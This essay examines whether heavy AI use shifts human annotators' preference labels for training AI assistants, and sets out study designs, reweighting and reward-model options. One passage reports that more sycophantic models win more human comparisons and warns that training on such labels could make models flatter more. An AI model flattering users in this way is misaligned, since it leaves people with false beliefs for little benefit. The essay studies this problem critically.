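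Suppose younger annotators choose the structured answer 60% of the time and older ones 45%, whether or not they use AI. If 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users are younger, the heavy pool chooses the structured answer 55.5% of the time and the light pool 51%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the study's target, even though AI exposure has no effect.

It makes more sense to compare heavy AI users with occasional users than with people who never use AI, because non-users are now few and unusual. At the 2.1% rate found in *PRISM-X*, a vendor would have to screen about 7,100 people to find 150 non-users, and many of them might have avoided AI for reasons that also affect what they think of its style.

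Heavy users are also more likely to consult a chatbot during the task, so researchers should have a random subset of each pool work under supervision, without access to AI tools. If the pools' labels differ only in unsupervised work, chatbot use during the task is a more likely explanation than earlier exposure to AI.

### What changed during labelling for Llama 2

Annotators gain exposure through their work, but the effect of that exposure is hard to measure from a vendor's records of a long project. For example, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches for Llama 2, released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from the models in training, and rated how much better their choice was. Over time, they answered "negligibly better" or "unsure" much more often, and "significantly better" less often.

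Meta attributed this trend to the difficulty of choosing between two good responses, as the models were improving at the same time. Months of reading AI responses could also have produced it, by making annotators harder to impress or less able to tell the responses apart. But annotators also moved on to more complex prompts, new people joined them, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words). The trend therefore can't be used to isolate the effect of experience.

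Meta could have separated some of these causes by repeating the same 50 pairs from the first batch in every later batch. The responses in those pairs would have stayed the same, so any change in how annotators judged them would have had another cause. Having new recruits judge them too would have helped distinguish the effect of experience on the project from wider changes in taste.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the same problem for their prediction that annotators increasingly prefer validating responses as they see more distressing material. They say that showing exposure causes this shift requires a design that separates exposure from changes in the tasks. Label patterns that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guidelines would weaken their hypothesis. A vendor could apply the same test to AI exposure.

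### Four ways to separate exposure from other causes

| Method | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or weighting | Whether a difference remains among annotators with similar recorded traits | Unrecorded differences, and people using AI because they already liked its style |
| Following the same annotators | Whether their choices shift as their AI use grows | Practice, new guidelines and other changes over the same period |
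| Random assignment | What several months of extra use, or of abstention, do to choices | Different effects after years of use, or on people who wouldn't take part |
| Judging old pairs again | Whether today's annotators choose differently from those before ChatGPT | Causes other than AI exposure for the change |

In matching, researchers compare each heavy user with a light user of similar age, education, first language and occupation. Weighting keeps everyone but counts some people more. In the age example, researchers would give younger light users more weight until they made up 70% of the light pool. The light pool's share of structured choices would then rise from 51% to 55.5%, and the false difference would vanish. Both methods require some overlap in these traits between the pools. If every programmer in the study is a heavy user, researchers can't tell from the data how programmers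 who rarely use AI would choose.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. If AI use makes people better at noticing padding, that skill is part of how exposure affects their choices. Matching heavy and light users on it would remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. They can more safely match on traits that AI use is unlikely to have changed, such as age, first language and education completed before 2022.

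The PRISM dataset allows a first comparison without new data collection because it records participants' AI use along with their age, education and English proficiency. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't judge shared pairs, but each rated up to four responses to their opening prompt. Researchers could test whether frequent AI users reacted differently to flattery or certain words. The dataset is less useful for studying length and formatting because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer. It also includes only about 110 daily users.

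Following the same annotators over time removes the effect of differences that don't change, such as first language. Suppose the share of structured choices rises from 50% to 54% among people whose AI use grew, and from 50% to 51% among people whose use stayed the same. The extra three points could be due to exposure, provided both groups would otherwise have changed equally. That assumption fails if, for example, the people who started using AI more also changed jobs.

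People can also change their minds about a response because they have learned whether it was any good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight participants later re-rated some of their own AI conversations. Some of their ratings changed after they ran the code a chatbot wrote, tried its ideas or checked its claims elsewhere. To avoid this, annotators should judge responses to other people's prompts that they have had no reason to act on.

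Random assignment deals with both recorded and unrecorded differences, because chance decides who uses AI more. Getting heavy users to give it up for months would be difficult, since many need it for work, and some would quietly keep using it. Researchers should compare the groups as assigned, even if some people don't follow the instructions, because leaving those people out would bring back self-selection. But imperfect compliance makes the effect look smaller. If 70% of the group assigned to daily AI use complies and 20% of the other group starts using it daily anyway, the measured effect will be about half the effect of actual use.

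Anthropic's public dataset includes well over 100,000 comparisons that annotators made before ChatGPT came out, when most people had not used a chatbot. Today's annotators could judge a sample of those pairs without seeing the original labels. If they chose longer responses more often than the earlier annotators did, taste might have changed. But the two groups might also differ in age, instructions or care, and the old labels can't be linked to the original annotators' backgrounds. Researchers should therefore have both heavy and light chatbot users judge the sample. An exposure effect would be more plausible if light users chose much as the earlier annotators did and only heavy users chose differently.

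Broukhim and colleagues provide a small example of this approach. Participants who read PRISM responses in their experiment rated them, on average, only 0.4 points out of 100 higher than the original participants had in 2023, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a big change, because average ratings can stay the same while people's choices between responses change. The comparison is also limited because the original participants rated answers to their own questions, while the later ones judged other people's conversations, and because PRISM dates from a year after ChatGPT's release.

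### A study that a vendor could run

A vendor could combine a comparison of heavy and light users with random assignment. It would recruit enough annotators that 300 light users and 150 heavy users finish the study. Light users would have used AI on at most two of the last 14 days, and heavy users would have used it almost every day for at least a year. Most workers on Prolific say they use ChatGPT weekly, so finding enough light users would probably mean screening more than a thousand people.

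The main outcome would be how often annotators choose a structured answer over a plain one with the same content. The researchers would prepare 2,000 such pairs and divide them at random into two sets, one for each round of judging. In the first round, each annotator would judge 100 pairs from the first set and 20 unedited pairs that everyone judges, then 10 repeats a few days later. A random third of the annotators in each group would work under supervision.

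The vendor would then randomly divide the light users into two groups of 150. One group would get a free chatbot subscription and be paid to use it for everyday tasks at least five days a week for three months. The chatbot would answer with headings and bullet points, as many do by default. The other group would carry on as before. With their consent, participants would share how many days they used AI, but not their conversations. Anyone could stop without losing access to other work. Neither group would judge AI responses for pay during the three months, so that project guidelines couldn't affect their taste.

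After three months, all 450 annotators would judge pairs from the second set under the same conditions. The researchers would compare the two groups of light users, adjusting for each person's choices in the first round. If the within-person correlation is 0.02 and personal tastes are otherwise stable, the study could detect a difference of about 2.3 points with this adjustment, compared with 2.9 without it. Before seeing any results, the researchers should publish their choice of main outcome and their analysis plan. Otherwise they could test many features and report only the one that happened to differ.

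The judging would be fairly cheap. People who read the responses in Broukhim and colleagues' study took an average of 79 seconds per prompt and were paid $12 an hour. At that speed and wage, two rounds of 130 comparisons for 450 people would take about 2,600 hours and cost roughly $31,000. A lab buying the same 117,000 labels at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each would pay at least $117,000. Recruitment, supervision and payment for three months of chatbot use would add to the cost.

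The strongest evidence for an exposure effect would be a clear difference in the second round between light users whom the vendor assigned to daily AI use and those who carried on as before. The difference would have to appear in supervised work too, because in unsupervised work it could come from the assigned users consulting a chatbot while judging. The effect could go in either direction. If the assigned users' labels also moved towards those of the existing heavy users, exposure would plausibly explain part of the original gap. A larger change among people who used AI on more days would add only a little support, because participants would have chosen how closely to follow the instructions.

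Similar choices by the two groups of light users would count against an effect of three months' use. An estimate of zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, would rule out the 2.5-point shift in the training example. But if many people hadn't followed their instructions, the study could still have missed an effect of that size from actual daily use. It also wouldn't rule out an effect on their taste for flattery or length, which would have to be tested with separate pairs.

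If the existing heavy users still differ from both groups of light users, the heavy users may have had different tastes from the start, or exposure may take years to have an effect. Asking the same participants to judge new pairs a year later would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the two light-user groups still differed in how much they used AI.

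## What should be done with the labels if the pools differ?

If heavy and light AI users label differently, whose labels are better depends on what the lab wants them for. If it wants an assistant that its users like, it should keep the labels from both pools and weight them to match those users. If it wants accurate or useful answers, it should test which pool's labels better predict accuracy or usefulness and give that pool more weight. No lab or vendor appears to have reported doing either based on annotators' exposure to AI.

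Suppose heavy AI users choose the structured answer about sleep 60% of the time and light users 45% (these numbers are invented), and a randomised study shows that AI use caused the whole difference. The lab would then know that AI use changed people's taste, but not whether their taste improved.

### Contamination or experience?

Those who see exposure as contamination would argue that heavy users may have learned their taste from chatbots. If chatbots had written plain paragraphs, heavy users might now prefer them. Their choices may therefore reflect which style chatbots used first, and a lab that trains on those choices passes the old model's habits to the new one. On this view, light users' labels are closer to what people would want if chatbots hadn't shaped their expectations.

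Such a loop could do more harm by reinforcing flattery than by reinforcing bullet points. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analysed about 49,000 choices that people in the UK and US made between two anonymous models. A model that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its opponent had 12% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for each model's overall strength. Yet sycophancy was almost unrelated to how well a model met the user's goal. Prolific doesn't report whether heavy AI users rewarded flattery more than light users did. If they did, training on their labels would make models flatter more, with little benefit to those users.

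But light users' taste is learned too. Someone who prefers paragraphs may have picked this up from school essays and newspapers, so a lab can't find an untouched taste by recruiting people who avoid chatbots. The better argument for calling heavy users' labels contaminated is that they aren't independent, because a lab that relies on them is judging its product by a taste that similar products created.

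The opposing view is that exposure to AI makes people better judges of its output. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the four annotators who didn't use AI for writing did no better than chance at recognising AI articles, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought people made fewer grammatical errors than AI. The frequent users knew which words chatbots overuse. A newcomer might be impressed by an answer that a regular user recognises as padding, although this experiment tested recognition and not preference.

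Heavy AI users also resemble the people who will use the model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back earlier participants and found that daily use had risen sixfold in two years. A lab that relied on light users for labels would be fitting its next model to a shrinking share of its users.

Familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI changed some correct entries, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer of the AI's errors in place. The study measured attitudes to AI, not exposure to it, and more than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey. The annotators also had AI help during the task, so the study doesn't show how heavy AI users would judge two responses unaided.

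The two views partly answer different questions. Light users can show a lab how a newcomer will react to its model, and heavy users can show how someone will react after a year of use. The views conflict only when the lab has to decide whether the change over that year was an improvement. People will be tempted to describe exposure to AI as experience when it moves labels in a direction they like, and as contamination when it doesn't. A lab should therefore decide what it wants from its annotators before it sees which pool prefers its model.

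### A precedent from food testing

Ares and Varela explain in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* that food companies traditionally use trained assessors to describe a product's taste and texture, and ordinary people who often consume it to say how much they like it. Trained assessors don't take part in tests of liking because they have learned to set their own preferences aside, and because a panel of about ten people can't represent a market. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2014), an international standard for such tests, defines a consumer as someone who uses the product and is neither an expert nor a trained assessor. It also requires the study plan to state any limits on participants' involvement in earlier studies.

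This precedent suggests treating two kinds of exposure differently. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at home is like the frequent consumer whom food companies want when they test how much people like a product. A contractor who has judged 20,000 responses under a lab's guidelines is more like a trained assessor. A lab that wants to know what users like could welcome annotators who use chatbots heavily in their own lives, but limit how much paid judging they have done.

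Food scientists still argue about the traditional division between trained assessors and consumers. Ares and Varela cite several studies in which consumers' average ratings of a product's characteristics were similar to those of trained assessors. They also report that trained assessors' advantage is mainly limited to the kinds of product they trained on. Experienced annotators might likewise lose some of their advantage when a new model writes in an unfamiliar way.

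### What the annotator's role implies

Coyne's three roles for annotators lead to different ways of settling the disagreement about the sleep answers.

If the annotators' job is to reproduce the designers' judgement, the better pool is the one that agrees with the designers more often. The designers could test this by labelling a few hundred pairs themselves, without seeing anyone else's choices, and comparing their labels with each pool's. According to Coyne, OpenAI's 2022 project used a similar test to select annotators, and agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate. If the designers prefer the plain answer, they can overrule the heavy users or add a rule about headings to the guidelines. Designers at an AI lab are probably heavy AI users themselves, and may agree with the heavy users for that reason. That isn't an error here, because the labels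 are only supposed to match the designers' judgement.

If annotators provide evidence about a fact, the lab has to specify the fact, for example which answer better helps people follow the advice. To test this, the lab could randomly give people with poor sleep one version or the other and ask a week later what they had done. If more people followed the structured advice, the heavy users made the better choice on this pair, regardless of how they acquired their preference. By repeating the test over many pairs, the lab could learn which pool's choices better predict which version people follow.

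Annotators can also provide evidence about what a population prefers. In that case, each pool shows what one part of the population likes, and both can be right. Coyne argues that a lab should then keep the percentages and not use agreement among annotators as a test of quality. Discarding light users as outliers would remove information the lab paid for.

If annotators have authority as representatives of the public, the lab needs a random or representative sample, regardless of what shaped its members' taste, and must agree to be bound by the result. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers would defeat the purpose, so Coyne considers this role incompatible with one in which annotators extend the designers' judgement.

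For matters of style, Coyne recommends the first role, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers want, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to users. That seems reasonable for headings, but most designers probably want a format that suits their users, so the lab still has to measure those users' preferences. Flattery can look like style, but it differs because a flattering answer may leave someone with a false belief. Coyne reserves authority for questions such as whether an assistant should take a position on a disputed election.

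One pair of answers can raise several of these issues, so Coyne advises labs to collect a separate judgement for each. Annotators would say which sleep answer is more accurate and, separately, which is better presented. A difference in taste for bullet points would then have less effect on the accuracy labels. This takes more work, and the lab still has to decide how much weight to give each judgement. People may also struggle to answer each question independently. When Prolific asked participants for five ratings of the same comparison, a single factor explained 65% of the variation, probably because people rated their overall favourite higher on everything. Giving each question to different annotators should reduce the problem.

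### Five options

| Option | Benefit | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report results by pool | Shows where heavy and light users disagree | Exposure records and enough people in both pools | Small pools differ by chance |
| Reweight the labels | Makes the data resemble a chosen population | Less precise results | A few unusual people get large weights |
| Give the reward model exposure as an input | Keeps every label and lets the lab change the mix later | An exposure record for every annotator | The model mistakes effects of age or occupation for exposure |
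| Keep a low-exposure pool for evaluation | Warns of drift towards heavy users' taste | Constant screening and recruitment | Members gain exposure, or don't represent users |
| Replace hidden AI use with designed assistance | Tells the lab what help annotators had | Building and testing the tool | The tool steers the labels |

The first four options deal with exposure to AI, and the last with AI use during the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* openly allowed AI help, but nobody appears to have reported using any of the first four to deal with exposure. Prolific comes closest, since it publishes model rankings by demographic group and plans to ask participants about their attitudes to AI.

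### Reporting and reweighting

Labels are worth reporting by pool even if exposure predicts little about any one person's judgments. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how individuals judge. Yet DeepSeek's models ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models ranked higher in the UK by a similar margin. A small shift in many people's choices can move the average enough to change a ranking, especially when the models are nearly tied.

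In reweighting, the lab gives some annotators' labels more influence in training. Suppose heavy users make up 80% of its annotators but only 30% of the people who use its assistant. The weight for each group is:

weight = share of target population / share of annotators

This gives weights of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for heavy users and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for light users. The structured answer's share falls from 57% in the raw labels to 49.5% after weighting, so the plain answer is narrowly preferred.

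The result also becomes less precise because it depends heavily on a few people. The effective number of annotators is:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 1,000 annotators, this is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390. If the light users are also unusual in some other way, the weights will magnify that difference too.

The lab must also decide whether to count people or conversations, a choice that statistics can't settle. If heavy users have 20 conversations a week and light users have two, the 30% who are heavy users account for 81% of conversations. Weighted by conversations, the structured answer wins with 57%, and the original labels need almost no correction. Counting conversations suits a lab that wants to satisfy its users as often as possible, while counting people gives occasional users an equal say.

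Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested reweighting by demographic traits in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They trained small Llama models on ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, aiming to make the raters match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. One version weighted all participants by their chance of selection for a representative panel. Another used only the comparisons from one panel of 145 people, which were 5,737 of the 57,750. An AI judge then compared the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

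The judge preferred the weighted model to one trained on unweighted ratings 52.0% of the time, and preferred the panel model to that same unweighted model 61.8% of the time. The gain from weighting is small. The weights and the panel were meant to represent the same population, so representativeness alone is unlikely to explain why the panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and its members may have happened to suit the test. The panel model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice, although it still came first after shorter training. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from the study's US group.

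None of the seven traits was AI use, although PRISM records it. A lab could add a quota for AI use, but a panel of 145 was already the largest that met the existing quotas, and another would probably shrink it. The lab would also need to know how much its target population uses AI. *HUMAINE*, which describes the methods behind Prolific's rankings, notes that open voting sites probably attract too many tech-savvy people, and corrects for this with recruited samples weighted to census data. A census of age and ethnicity doesn't measure daily chatbot use, so the lab would need a survey or its own usage records.

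### Exposure as an input to the reward model

A lab could instead keep all the labels at their original weight and tell the reward model how much AI each annotator had used. The score gap between answers A and B would then depend on exposure, E:

d(E) = r(A, E) − r(B, E)

In the sleep example, the gap in favour of the structured answer is about 0.41 for heavy users and −0.20 for light users. When training the assistant, the lab could average the two scores in any proportion. With 30% heavy users, the average gap is about −0.02, nearly the same as with reweighting. But if the lab later changed the mix, it could reuse the same reward model.

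A lab could also use heavy users' scores for heavy users and light users' scores for everyone else. Each group would get the format it prefers, but heavy users would see even more of the style that had shaped their taste. A lab worried about contamination could set exposure to zero, but if almost all its annotators have used AI, the reward model's scores at that setting would be guesses, based on little or no data from people who haven't. If light users are mostly older, a low setting would also reproduce older people's taste.

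Existing methods let a model use information about annotators, but none appears to use their exposure to AI. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares predictions of people's ratings based on no information about the person, on demographics, on their past ratings, or on a written description of their values. That description could easily mention AI use. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts a reward model's scores to each annotator by shifting and rescaling them. This helps when people use a rating scale differently, but it wouldn't capture a preference for headings, because shifting and rescaling all the scores normally doesn't change which answer scores highest.

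Information about the annotator has done little to improve predictions so far. Prolific's methods correctly predicted which model a person would choose about 66% of the time, and giving an AI judge the person's past reasoning made little difference. In Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X*, after full conversations, people ranked the model adapted to them first not significantly more or less often than the model trained on everyone's ratings.

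However, predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether to include exposure. If heavy users choose structured answers 53% of the time and light users 50%, guessing "structured" for everyone is as accurate as any guess based on exposure. But training could still turn that three-point difference into a noticeable tendency in the model. The lab should instead check whether the predicted percentages are right for each pool.

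### A low-exposure pool for evaluation

A lab could train on everyone's labels and have a small group of light users judge each new version of the model. If heavy users liked each version better and light users didn't, the lab would know it was fitting the model to experienced users' taste. It could look at the answers and decide whether this was a problem. Heavy users should judge each version too, just as a company wouldn't test coffee only on people who rarely drink it.

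The group gains exposure by doing the work, since each member reads 200 AI responses in an evaluation of 100 comparisons. A lab that needs 130 people for each monthly evaluation and lets nobody take part more than twice a year would need 780 people a year, and would have to screen them to confirm that they are still light users. Their AI use outside the evaluations will change too. Judging by *PRISM-X*, about nine in ten members of a group of non-users recruited in 2023 would have started using AI by 2025.

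Selecting annotators who rarely use AI may also produce a group that is older, poorer or concentrated in countries where fewer people use it. The lab could set quotas for age, income and country, but young professionals who rarely use AI may be hard to find and unusual in other ways.

Keeping light users' labels for evaluation only is also hard. If the lab tries 20 versions and releases the one that light users like best, those users' taste has shaped the model even though their labels never entered the training data. To use their labels only as a warning, the lab should choose the version by other means before consulting them.

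### Assistance in place of hidden AI use

If the pools differ partly because heavy users secretly consult chatbots during the task, reweighting by exposure addresses the wrong cause. Since bans only partly work, the lab could build AI help into the labelling screen and record who used it. In the fact-checking experiments, the safest form of help was showing evidence without a verdict. Built-in help would not change the tastes annotators bring to the task, and some may still open another chatbot.

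Built-in help can introduce its own bias, as the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed. Annotators' approval of the help is a poor safeguard, because it doesn't show how far the tool moved their labels. In that experiment, annotators found the suggestions helpful, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with no notable difference between the two models or the ways of presenting the tags.

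Whether such influence is acceptable again depends on the annotators' role. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare routes in a simple driving game and trained some of them to choose by a particular rule. Their choices then matched the rule closely. A lab that wants annotators to extend its designers' judgement could deliberately use training or a labelling screen in this way. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, the same influence would replace their preferences with the lab's.

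Heavy and light AI users may also respond differently to the same help. In *Bias in the Loop*, bonuses for the most accurate annotators made no meaningful difference to how well they corrected the AI's work, so a lab can't count on pay to remove the difference. The lab could show the help on a random half of the pairs and compare each pool's choices with and without it. If the help changed one pool's labels much more than the other's, the lab could revise the tool before using the labels for training.
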